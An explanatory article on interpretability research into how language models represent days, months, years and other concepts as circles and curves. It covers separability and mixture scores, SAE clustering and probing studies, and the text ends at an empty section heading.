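# Multidimensional concepts in language models: how days, colours and numbers are represented

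## What does it mean for a concept to be one direction in a language model?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network turns each word into a long list of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers encode and how the model computes with them. Much of their work is based on the assumption that each concept, such as anger or the French language, has its own direction in the space of these lists, much as north has a direction on a map. This assumption looks too simple for some concepts. Researchers have found days of the week, months, colours and whole numbers represented on circles, spirals and curved surfaces that span several directions. A concept that needs several directions is called a multidimensional feature.

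### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, the embedding then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and the token's running activation from the first layer to the last is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. Each list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI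 model that interpretability researchers still often use, has 768 numbers per list.

An activation of 768 numbers is also an arrow in a 768-dimensional space, so it has a direction. The model's layers process this arrow through dot products. A dot product multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry in a list of weights and adds up the results. For example, an activation of (3, 1) and weights of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the weights form an arrow of length 1, as these do, the dot product is the distance that the activation extends in the direction of the weights. It is zero when the two are perpendicular.

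Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both read the residual stream by taking dot products and write to it by adding vectors. A neuron in the MLP, for instance, takes one dot product, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result scales the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. A concept that lies along one direction is therefore easy for the next layer to use, because a single neuron can detect it in one step.

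The 768 separate entries, however, have no special role in the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions anywhere in the space and do not expect a single entry to mean anything on its own.

### Two claims under one name

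The idea is older than transformers. In word embeddings from 2013, the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", came out close to the list for "queen". The modern version goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" for a property of the input that the network encodes, and propose that each feature has a fixed direction W. When several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is their sum:

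activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. In practice, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the dot product of an activation with a feature's direction measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

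The formula combines two claims. The first is that an activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set. The second is that every feature has exactly one dimension, so a single number, its strength, describes it fully in a given text. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute only the second claim.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, soon agreed that its definition was confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah uses "linear" only to mean that two features together are represented by the sum of their representations, and that a more intense feature has the same representation scaled up. Olah thinks this property matters more than whether each feature has one dimension, because most interpretability methods would carry over with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions.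 If features did not add, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights would be open again.

Not everyone has adopted this usage. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still finds no consensus on how to state the hypothesis, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat it as a family of different claims. Lee and colleagues argue that one can test it only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts. The hypothesis holds up poorly as a universal law. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

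### Storing more features than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but text involves far more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and relies on few features being present at once.

Two dimensions can represent three features if the features seldom occur together. For example, features A, B and C could have directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products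 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU both features appear at half their true strength.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed small networks learning arrangements like this. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so ReLU alone no longer removes the interference, and the network learned a slight negative bias to remove it.

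Higher dimensions have room for many more features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k features are present at a time, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and recover each one, within a small error, by a dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features can thus grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This works if the dot product of any two feature directions is within ε/k of zero, because k features present at once then change each recovered value by at most ε.

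That proof shows that storing features this way is possible, but that large language models do so is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### How researchers examine activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Researchers plot the activations along the first two or three of these directions, since 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly. The plot leaves out the small components, which look like noise, but Olah warns in a note for Anthropic that they may be essential to the true shape.

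A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from activations. Its accuracy depends heavily on which property they choose. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

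A probe's direction does not have to match the direction of the feature it reads. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy". Garg and colleagues show that the condition that matters in general is that each probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

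Probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then infer what an entry represents from the texts in which it is active. In 2024, Anthropic used this method to find an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The method assumes both claims of the hypothesis, since each dictionary entry is one direction.

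To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In patching, they run the model on two inputs, replace part of one activation with the same part from the other, and measure how the output changes. Suppose the inputs are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If swapping only the part of the activation that lies along a few directions changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those directions carry the country. In steering, researchers use a single input, move an activation along a chosen direction or path, and observe what the model writes. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge entry, Claude wrote more about the bridge.

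### Seven days on a line and on a circle

If a model stored the days of the week along one direction, Monday might sit at 0, Tuesday at 1, and so on to Sunday at 6. Monday and Tuesday would be 1 apart, but Sunday and Monday would be 6 apart, further than any other pair, even though they are also consecutive days.

The seven days cannot be placed at separate points on a line so that all neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, are the same distance apart. If Tuesday is one step from Monday, Wednesday must be one step further in the same direction, because a step back would put it on top of Monday. The same holds for each later day, so Sunday ends up six steps from Monday.

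The sum formula also allows each day to have its own direction, which gives seven one-dimensional features that are either present or absent. But if the seven directions are perpendicular and of length 1, every pair of days is 1.41 apart. Monday is then no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, so the distances between days don't reflect the order of the week.

Days spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 stay in order, and each step from one day to the next is a turn of about 51 degrees. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78).

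| Distance between | On a line | Separate directions | On a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| Monday and Thursday | 3 | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| Monday and Sunday | 6 | 1.41 | 0.87 |

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Every pair of neighbouring days is then about 0.87 apart, and "one day later" is the same rotation for all seven. This arrangement needs two directions, because the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle like this in two language models.

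The weekday circle contradicts the claim that each concept is a single direction, but not the claim that concepts add together. The circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace, and the arrow for Tuesday still adds to the arrows for everything else in the sentence. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state the hypothesis in a form that covers both single directions and circles. Each feature has its own subspace of one or more dimensions and contributes an arrow from within it, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. In the ordinary hypothesis the subspace is a line, so the arrow always points the same way, while for weekdays the arrow's direction within the plane depends on the day.

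The weekday's two coordinates in the plane depend on each other, so they aren't two separate features. If the first is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78. Engels and colleagues build this kind of dependence into a formal test. A ring in a plot doesn't prove that a feature is multidimensional, since the five corners of the pentagon in the toy network also lie on a ring, and each of them is a separate one-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that ordered circles like the one the months form can also emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features.

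## How can a multidimensional feature be told apart from several one-dimensional ones?

The weekday circle lies in a plane, so one can always describe it as two one-dimensional features, one for each coordinate. The same is true of anything stored in a plane, so a useful definition of a two-dimensional feature has to distinguish planes that hold two separate features from planes that hold a single one. Roughly, Engels and colleagues call a feature multidimensional if its coordinates are statistically dependent across many texts and no change of axes removes the dependence.

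In their definition, a feature is a function f that takes certain inputs and returns a short list of numbers. The weekday feature is active on tokens that name a day, and returns two numbers for each. Over a large body of text these numbers form a cloud of points, and the definition concerns only how the points are distributed. Rotating or shifting the cloud changes the coordinates but not its shape:

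(a, b) = Rf + c

Here R is a rotation, c is a shift, and a and b are two groups of coordinates (in a plane, just two coordinates). A feature is reducible if some choice of R and c meets at least one of two conditions:

- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The value of a gives no information about the value of b.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) q(a, b). A share w of the points has b exactly equal to zero, and the remaining points, with distribution q, lie elsewhere.

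If no rotation and shift meets either condition, the feature is irreducible.

### Latitude, longitude and dog breeds

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. A token such as "Paris" has both, so they always occur together and fit naturally into one plane. But if a place's latitude gives no clue to its longitude, two one-dimensional features describe the plane fully. Real places' latitudes and longitudes are only roughly independent. At 150° west, for example, there is little land besides Alaska and some Pacific islands, so the longitude narrows down the latitude.

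The rotation matters because researchers don't know in advance which axes to use. If the points fill a square evenly, their two coordinates are independent when the axes are parallel to its sides, but not when the axes run along its diagonals, because a point near the end of one diagonal must be near the middle of the other. The square still counts as separable, because one suitable pair of axes is enough.

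Dog breeds are an example of a mixture. A model could give each breed its own coordinate, with a poodle at (1, 0, 0), a beagle at (0, 1, 0) and a corgi at (0, 0, 1), which is known as a one-hot code. These coordinates depend on each other, since a poodle can't also be a beagle. On poodle tokens the other two coordinates are both 0, and on beagle and corgi tokens one of them is 1, so "poodle" splits off as a separate feature. The same step then separates beagles from corgis, leaving three one-dimensional features that never occur together. Seven perpendicular weekday directions would split up in the same way.

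### Seven exact points on a circle

The weekdays are evenly spaced on the circle, with Monday at (1, 0), so each day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. Suppose texts mention all seven days equally often. Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62, but only Tuesday has a sine of 0.78. If the coordinates were independent, 2/7 × 1/7 = 2/49 of the points would have both values. The actual share is 1/7, the share of Tuesdays, so the coordinates are dependent.

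No rotation removes this dependence. Mutual information measures it as the average number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. Identifying one of seven equally likely days takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. In most orientations each coordinate alone identifies the day, so the mutual information is 2.81 bits. It is lowest when one axis passes through a day, as it does here through Monday. The sine still identifies every day, but the cosine leaves two possible days in six cases out of seven. This lowers the mutual information by 6/7 of a bit to 1.95 bits, well above the zero that separability requires.

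The mixture condition is harder to judge. If a is the sine and b is the cosine minus 0.62, then b = 0 for Tuesday and Sunday but not for the other five days. The line through those two days holds 2/7 of the points, so the formula is satisfied with w = 2/7. Taken literally, the formula makes the weekday heptagon reducible, along with any other finite set of exact points, because a line through any of them holds a positive share.

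Engels and colleagues also state the condition in words, as two features that cannot be active at the same time, which is stricter. Each day would need either a = 0 or b = 0, so all seven days would have to lie on two perpendicular lines. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the two lines can hold at most four of the seven days. Under this wording the heptagon is irreducible and the dog breeds are still a mixture, which is surely the intended result.

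Real activations are also noisy, because the surrounding words push each "Tuesday" to a slightly different place. The seven points become seven small clouds, and no exact line contains a positive share of a smooth cloud. A slightly noisy code for dog breeds would therefore fail the strict condition too. Since the condition accepts every feature made of exact points and almost none with noise, the test depends in practice on a graded version.

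### Scores for reducibility

Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation achieves:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ), over all directions v and shifts c

If v has length 1, |v·f + c| is a point's distance from the line, and the square root is the points' typical distance from it. With ε = 0.1, the value Engels and colleagues use, a point counts as on the line if its distance is less than a tenth of the typical distance. A feature looks irreducible if S is high and M is low.

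To compute S in a plane, they try 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and use it to estimate the mutual information. To compute M, they use gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps, to search for the band containing the most points.

For the exact heptagon, the best band contains two days, so M is 2/7, or about 0.29. An evenly filled circle scores about 0.22, because a band just inside the edge follows the curve for some distance. As ε shrinks, the circle's score falls towards zero, while the heptagon's stays at 2/7. The table compares the heptagon with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, the pentagon that a toy network learned for five separate features, and the weekday points that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The first three rows are exact calculations, and the last gives their measurements.

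| Points in the plane | Separability index S, in bits | Mixture index M, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Seven weekdays at the corners of a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Five separate features at the corners of a pentagon, one active at a time | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 Small (Engels and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Both scores matter. For example, very few of the Gaussian cloud's points lie in any one band, but the cloud is still separable because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

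Neither score has a cut-off. Engels and colleagues treat 25.9% of points in the band as a sign that one of their artificial features is a mixture, but they still count the GPT-2 weekdays, at 47.5%, as a good candidate because typical groups of features in GPT-2 do worse on both scores. The test therefore ranks candidates within a model and can't establish that any one of them is irreducible.

The pentagon is a more serious problem. If its five features appear one at a time and at full strength, both scores rate them as more irreducible than the GPT-2 weekdays. The scores depend only on where the points lie, so they can't distinguish five features squeezed into a plane from one feature with five values. If the features are separate, two will sometimes occur together, and their sum will usually lie off the pentagon. But networks pack features this tightly only when they rarely occur together,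 so there may be few such points.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and that the scores give a possibly subjective degree of reducibility. In an appendix they describe an alternative based on interventions. It uses a fixed set of prompts, such as sums with weekdays, and a subspace of the model's activations. Replacing the part of an activation that lies in this subspace with the same part from another prompt must make the model give the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces with the same property, and if running the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. This comes closer to testing what the model uses as one unit. Engels and colleagues did not make it their main definition because it needs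 a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search models for features without knowing in advance what to look for.

### Superposition with planes

With irreducible features defined, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis, with a subspace in place of each single direction:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is an irreducible feature with one or a few coordinates, and each V is a matrix whose columns span that feature's subspace. For weekdays in GPT-2 Small, V would have two columns of 768 numbers, and Tuesday would add 0.62 times the first column plus 0.78 times the second. The rest of the hypothesis stays the same, but "nearly perpendicular" now applies to whole subspaces: any arrow of length 1 in one subspace has a dot product within δ of zero with any such arrow in another.

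An activation that fits the new formula also fits the old one, since one can write a two-dimensional feature as two one-dimensional ones. The new hypothesis is stricter because it puts coordinates that depend on each other into the same feature, while the old one does not specify how much its separate features depend on each other.

Planes take up more room than lines. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of features that fit can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the model's activation space, but in their construction the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension. If the largest features are planes, the exponent is a quarter of its value for lines. Their upper bound on the number of features is far higher, so the true reduction could lie anywhere in a wide range. If it is large, training should strongly favour storing each concept in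 as few dimensions as possible.

### "Multidimensional" and "non-linear"

The paper was first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which suggested that the sum formula had failed. It prompted Chris Olah's note for Anthropic, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* (2024). The note gives two requirements for linearity, addition and scaling, and a multidimensional feature can meet both.

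Scaling restricts the feature's shape. If Tuesday at full strength lies at (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday at half strength must lie at (0.31, 0.39), on the same ray from the origin (or from another fixed point, if the model adds a constant). The whole circle contracts towards that point as the intensity falls, but turning Tuesday into Wednesday requires a change of angle.

Each ray acts like a one-dimensional feature for one day, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" can work even if the model stores the week in a plane. But the circle has infinitely many rays, and none is special. Neighbouring rays are also hard to tell apart, since a probe along Tuesday's ray gives 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. Olah considered adding a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but was unsure how to state it. Garg and colleagues later made a similar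 distinction between whether a model stores features linearly and whether a linear function can read them.

Olah grants that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, but proposes continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between the days have their own meaning. Checking for such meaning, which the two scores can't do, could distinguish a multidimensional feature from the pentagon, where a point halfway between two corners would just mean that both features are present at half strength.

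Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. In the published version, they call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. The new title includes the words "One-Dimensionally Linear".

### Can one-dimensional features explain the same shapes?

The case for one-dimensional features has also become stronger. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sums of a few one-dimensional features, which they call atoms, with directions that are sufficiently independent of each other. They prove that if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, no other set describes the activations as compactly. A set with fewer features must use at least twice as many of them for some texts. If the assumption holds, which features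 a model has doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of axes.

They tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 dictionary entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. This is good evidence that many one-dimensional features are stable, but we can learn little from it about weekdays in particular. The theory requires any small group of atoms to be linearly independent, so a plane can hold at most two atoms. It would therefore have to describe the weekday circle with a few atoms whose strengths vary together. Peng and colleagues point out that if two atoms always occur together in the data, the data can't be used to separate them. "A few linked atoms" and "one multidimensional feature" then fit the same activations.

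Choosing between one multidimensional feature and several one-dimensional ones is sometimes mainly a matter of convenience. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model decides where to break a line of text, treats separate features and a continuous curve as equivalent descriptions in some cases. Separate features are easier to discover automatically, but they split one mechanism into many small pieces.

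Researchers can also start from individual SAE entries and look for groups that belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) does this with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. For each pair of entries, the model has a coupling that measures how strongly their activity is linked after accounting for all the others. Groups of strongly coupled entries are candidates for a single multidimensional feature, whether the entries tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This is still a statistical criterion, but it covers many directions at once, whereas Engels and colleagues computed their scores only in planes.

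The number of dimensions a feature appears to have also depends on the method that extracts it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders whose individual features can span several dimensions, trained on one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5. Five dimensions captured most features well in one version, but the features consistently spread over many dimensions in another version with different constraints.

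### A representation that breaks the sum formula

A true exception to linearity looks quite different from a circle. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running list of numbers. All of them learned the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

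The smallest networks encoded a symbol's position by size. A symbol had the same direction wherever it occurred, and a later position made its arrow shorter. Suppose symbol A is (1, 0), symbol B is (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the dominant symbol, A, and subtracts it, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B now dominates, and subtracting it leaves the last A. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

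No direction represents "the second symbol is B". In the example, the second coordinate works like a decimal number whose digits record where B occurs. It is 0.10 for A, B, A and 1.10 for B, B, A, but 1.00 for B, A, A. Because 1.00 lies between the other two values, no threshold can separate the sequences with B in second place from the others. The first coordinate doesn't help either, because the two always add up to 1.11. The scaling requirement says that shrinking a feature should only make it weaker, as it does for Tuesday. Onion representations break this requirement, because shrinking A to a tenth of its size turns it into an A in the next position.

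Csordás and colleagues checked this by looking for a separate linear subspace for each position and swapping its contents between sequences. The swap worked every time in networks with a list of 1,024 numbers but never in those with 64, where subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked only 1% of the time. They then replaced a symbol by subtracting its arrow and adding the new symbol's arrow, both scaled to suit the position. This produced the right sequence 87% of the time in the networks with 64 numbers. When they stopped the main scaling parameters from adapting to the position, accuracy fell to 21%.

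The scaled swap also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses onions. The evidence is convincing for the small networks because linear methods failed there, and the same search found linear subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input.

Csordás and colleagues estimate that a separate direction for each symbol in each position would take about 300 directions in a space of 64 dimensions. The onion, which marks position by size, needs only 30, but it suits only a memory that the network reads in a fixed order. They suspect that language models might face similar pressure to save directions, since they store a very large number of features in a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers.

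## What shapes do days, months and years take inside language models?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so they looked for groups of entries that together describe one multidimensional feature. Their method relies on how an SAE reconstructs a circle.

### Finding circles in a dictionary of directions

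An SAE can rebuild any point in a plane with two entries, one for each axis, but it would need both for almost every point. If the points lie on a circle, an SAE with more entries can reduce its penalty for using many at once by spreading them around the circle and using only those nearest to each point. In tests on artificial data by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with two entries used both on every point of a circle, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some at a time.

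Neighbouring entries on a circle therefore point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 for two arrows with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If an SAE had one entry per weekday, at the corners of a heptagon, neighbouring entries would have a similarity of 0.62, while entries for unrelated features would be close to 0. Monday and Thursday point almost opposite ways, but Tuesday and Wednesday connect them in a chain. The search has four steps:

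1. Sort the SAE's entries into clusters that high cosine similarities link together.
2. Run many texts through the model and rebuild each activation from the entries of one cluster alone, skipping tokens on which none of them is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and plot them.
4. Compute the separability and mixture indices in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and average each index over the planes.

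Rebuilding a token's representation from one cluster leaves out the rest of the information in it. Suppose "Tuesday" in a news report activates 40 entries, three of which belong to the weekday cluster. Only those three contribute to the plot, so differences in topic or grammar don't obscure the day.

Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial points in ten dimensions, each on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. Clustering the SAE's 64 entries recovered both circles almost exactly.

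### Rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. It grouped the autoencoder's roughly 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters and examined plots of about 500 of those clusters. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order.

The researchers ranked 1,000 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different combination of the two indices put weekdays 8th and years 12th but months only 105th. Since they had already picked out the three rings by eye, the rankings mainly show that the indices agree with human judgement. The indices also pick out many clusters that nobody can yet interpret, including one for the word "such" and one for the letter B near the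 top of the ranking.

The rings appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, or how strongly the feature is present, and a stronger "Tuesday" also lies further from the centre of the ring. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, with the days around it and the intensity along its length. The scaling requirement for linear features predicts this shape.

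Engels and colleagues found similar results in Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters released in 2023. They trained their own SAEs on it, with 65,536 entries each. For layer 8, they linked each entry to its two most similar entries, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected about 2,000 by eye. Days of the week and months again formed rings. The word "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

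They found no other clear example in Mistral. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering misses them. The weekday cluster depends on the similarity cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, everything merges into one cluster, and if it is too high, each entry ends up in its own cluster.

### The same rings in three dimensions

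A two-dimensional plot can hide a bend, just as a hoop whose rim rises and falls looks like a flat circle from directly above. Modell and colleagues took the weekday and month activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B and rebuilt them with an SAE as before. They then scaled every activation to length 1, which removes the intensity, and plotted three components instead of two. Both rings bend up and down along the third component.

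Modell and colleagues argue that bends make more information available to the next layer. On the flat weekday circle, a probe that gives 1 for Tuesday also gives 0.62 for the neighbouring days. Suppose the loop also winds around a second plane at twice the speed, so that a day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). A probe for Tuesday can then give 1 for Tuesday and no more than 0.20 for any other day, although the days still lie on a single loop.

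The same team also studied dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a text into one list of 3,072 numbers. The lists for the 365 dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed a loop. Distance along the loop was nearly proportional to the number of days between two dates, with a correlation of 0.97. This is better evidence for a continuous shape than the weekday ring, because 365 points leave much smaller gaps than seven.

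Years don't repeat, so 1999 should not lead back to 1900. Viewed in three dimensions, GPT-2 Small's representations of the twentieth-century years lie along a curve with two ends. Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along the shortest route through these links. Ordering the years by this distance almost exactly matched the calendar, with rank correlations of 0.97 (Kendall) and over 0.99 (Spearman).

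Later years lay further apart, however. The distances fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, once Modell and colleagues replaced each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale the ten years from 1989 to 1999 cover log(30/20) ≈ 0.41, more than four times as much as the ten years from 1900 to 1910, which cover log(119/109) ≈ 0.09. They tried the logarithm after even spacing had failed, so the formula describes this one curve well but doesn't establish a general rule.

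### Reading years and places with a straight line

An earlier study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), found a simpler structure. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models to predict the dates and locations of works, people and places from the activation at the last token of each name. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

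In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probes reached an R² of 0.79 for the release dates of songs, films and books, 0.80 for the latitude and longitude of places in the United States and 0.88 for places around the world. More flexible probes, with 256 neurons each, did only slightly better on places (0.82 for the United States and 0.90 for the world) and worse on release dates (0.75). Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that these models represent time and space linearly.

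A linear probe can predict the year accurately even if the years lie along a bent curve. A spiral staircase winds around, but its height increases steadily, so a linear probe for height would work perfectly. High accuracy means that the activations have a direction along which the year increases, but it shows little about the other directions.

A probe can also create geometry that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model only had a separate feature for each country, a probe could read latitude by giving each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude. They therefore trained probes with one whole country, state or decade left out and tested them on the missing block. Their error measure is the share of other places whose predictions fall closer to the true location than the place's own prediction, so random guessing gives 0.5. For world places in the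 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the probe had not seen the country. The probe put most missing countries on the correct side of the others but at the wrong distance. For release dates, leaving out a decade made little difference (0.147 against 0.158). The results support a real map and timeline, though Gurnee and Tegmark call them only weak evidence, as models could have features for regions or periods that don't follow borders or decades.

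### Letting the probe choose what to read

A standard probe needs a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced, also searches for the target. It looks for a function f of the year and a set of weights w that make

(f(year) − w·activation − b)²

as small as possible on average, where b is a constant. The function must average zero and have a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. A penalty on sharp bends keeps it smooth. The probe then repeats the search for another function that is uncorrelated with those already found, and so on, until new functions no longer predict anything on unseen examples.

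Each function shows something about the year that later layers could read with a single dot product. To recover the curve, the probe uses regression to find the direction u in which the activations move as each function changes:

curve(year) = u₁f₁(year) + u₂f₂(year) + …

The curve would be a straight line if the year itself were the only function that could be read, and each additional function adds a bend.

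Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set was used for training and half for testing. The function that was easiest to read was almost exactly the release year, which confirms the earlier result. Combinations of the top five functions each picked out roughly one decade, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, the best function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude, and combinations of the top 32 often picked out a single state.

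The timeline in Llama 2 has several readable dimensions, but it is less certain that they form one smooth curve. The probe considers only smooth functions, so some of the smoothness comes from the method, and separate features for states or decades could produce much the same result. The method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation, which is not true of real works. Hardly any hip-hop songs date from before 1979, for example, so a direction for hip-hop could end up in the curve for time.

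Modell also tested whether the curve affects the model's answers. For 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, he added the curve's point for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title and measured the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. The probability rose when he did this in the early and middle layers, peaked at around layers 8 to 14, and returned to its normal level by layer 20. He compared these results only with unchanged runs, so they show that the curve influences the answer, but not that following it works better than moving along a straight line.

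### Comparing rival shapes

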